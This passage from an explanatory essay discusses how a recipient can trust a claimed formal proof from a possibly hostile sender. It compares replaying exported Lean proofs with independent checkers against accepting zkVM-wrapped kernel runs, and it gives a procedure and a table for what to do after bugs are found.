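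But suppose the mathematician accepts the theorem about SP1 because of an argument made with SP1. If the circuit has a gap, a cheater can use it to forge this argument too, so we should expect an accepted argument from a cheater whether or not the circuit is sound. If the mathematician put the chance of a gap at 500 in a million beforehand, the argument is no reason to lower that figure.

Two of the uses the Ix developers propose could run into this problem: a zkVM could include a proof of its own correctness with every argument it produces, and one version of a system could certify the next. Either could be a convenient way to distribute evidence, but somebody has to check the first version by other means. Otherwise, a gap in it could let a cheater certify every later version.

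Even a properly replayed proof about the circuit doesn't reduce C to zero, because such proofs still assume a lot, and verifying the zkVM doesn't affect S or K. If G and C were both zero, the bound for a wrapped run in the illustration would fall to 1,220 per million, almost the same as the 1,250 for a replay. Lowering K requires improving the checker itself, for instance with a proof like con-leche's that the checker never accepts a contradiction. Other kernels can check that proof too. The Arena includes a 669 MB test called "con-leche", apparently an export of that project, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it.

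Bolton Bailey joked about an infinite tree in which every system has two successors, one made by applying a SNARK to it and the other by formally verifying it. He said programmers had already built everything on the first two levels. However many times someone applies these steps, a recipient still has to start by running some program directly and trusting the result.

### A procedure for the recipient

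The comparison leads to the following procedure for someone who receives a claimed theorem from a possibly hostile sender.

1. Write the formal statement yourself and decide which axioms to allow. Look for trivial ways to satisfy or refute it.
2. If you can get the full proof, replay the exported text with up-to-date versions of the official kernel and at least one checker with its own code. If a lot depends on the result, add more checkers and use a second computer.
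3. If you can't run a checker, choose several people at random after the proof arrives and ask them to replay it with different checkers.
4. If the sender withholds the proof, find out why. A published hash is enough to protect priority, and confidential referees are often enough to protect a secret.
5. Accept a wrapped kernel run if nobody else may see the proof, or if a program has to act on the result at once and can't replay the proof. Before you do, compute the verifying key from reviewed source code and an anchor that covers the definitions. Confirm that the guest's checker has every known fix and that the cryptography provides at least 100 bits of proved security. Record the date of arrival, and ask the sender to keep the file whose hash is among the public values.
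6. Delay anything you can't undo, such as paying a prize, until other people have had time to examine the evidence.

Rute recommended something close to the second step for Fomin's marketplace. He wanted Comparator to check the statement and the axioms, and every available external checker to examine the exported proof. He thought such a system would be very secure, and that anyone who found a flaw in it might deserve at least $1,000.

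What to do after a bug comes to light depends on where it was and on what the recipient has kept.

| Location of the bug | Recipient who replayed and kept the full proof | Recipient who has only an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Replay with the repaired version | Ask for a new argument made with the repaired checker |
| Guest's input handling or compiler | No action needed | Ask for a new argument under the new verifying key |
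| Circuit | No action needed | Ask for a new argument from the repaired zkVM |
| Verifier's code | No action needed | Run the repaired verifier on the stored argument |
| Cryptography or trusted setup | No action needed | Ask for a new argument, unless the old one clearly dates from before anyone could have forged it |

After the Collatz affair, Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their proofs with the repaired kernel. He noted that the bug undermined the evidence for any affected proof until someone rechecked it. Anyone who built on the theorem also has to wait for the result.

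The recipient should therefore keep the exported proof, the formal statement, the list of permitted axioms, and a record of which checker versions accepted the proof. These take up little space; even the export of Mathlib fits on an ordinary memory stick. A recipient who has kept only a cryptographic argument made with a faulty checker, and can no longer reach the stranger, should treat the conjecture as unproved.
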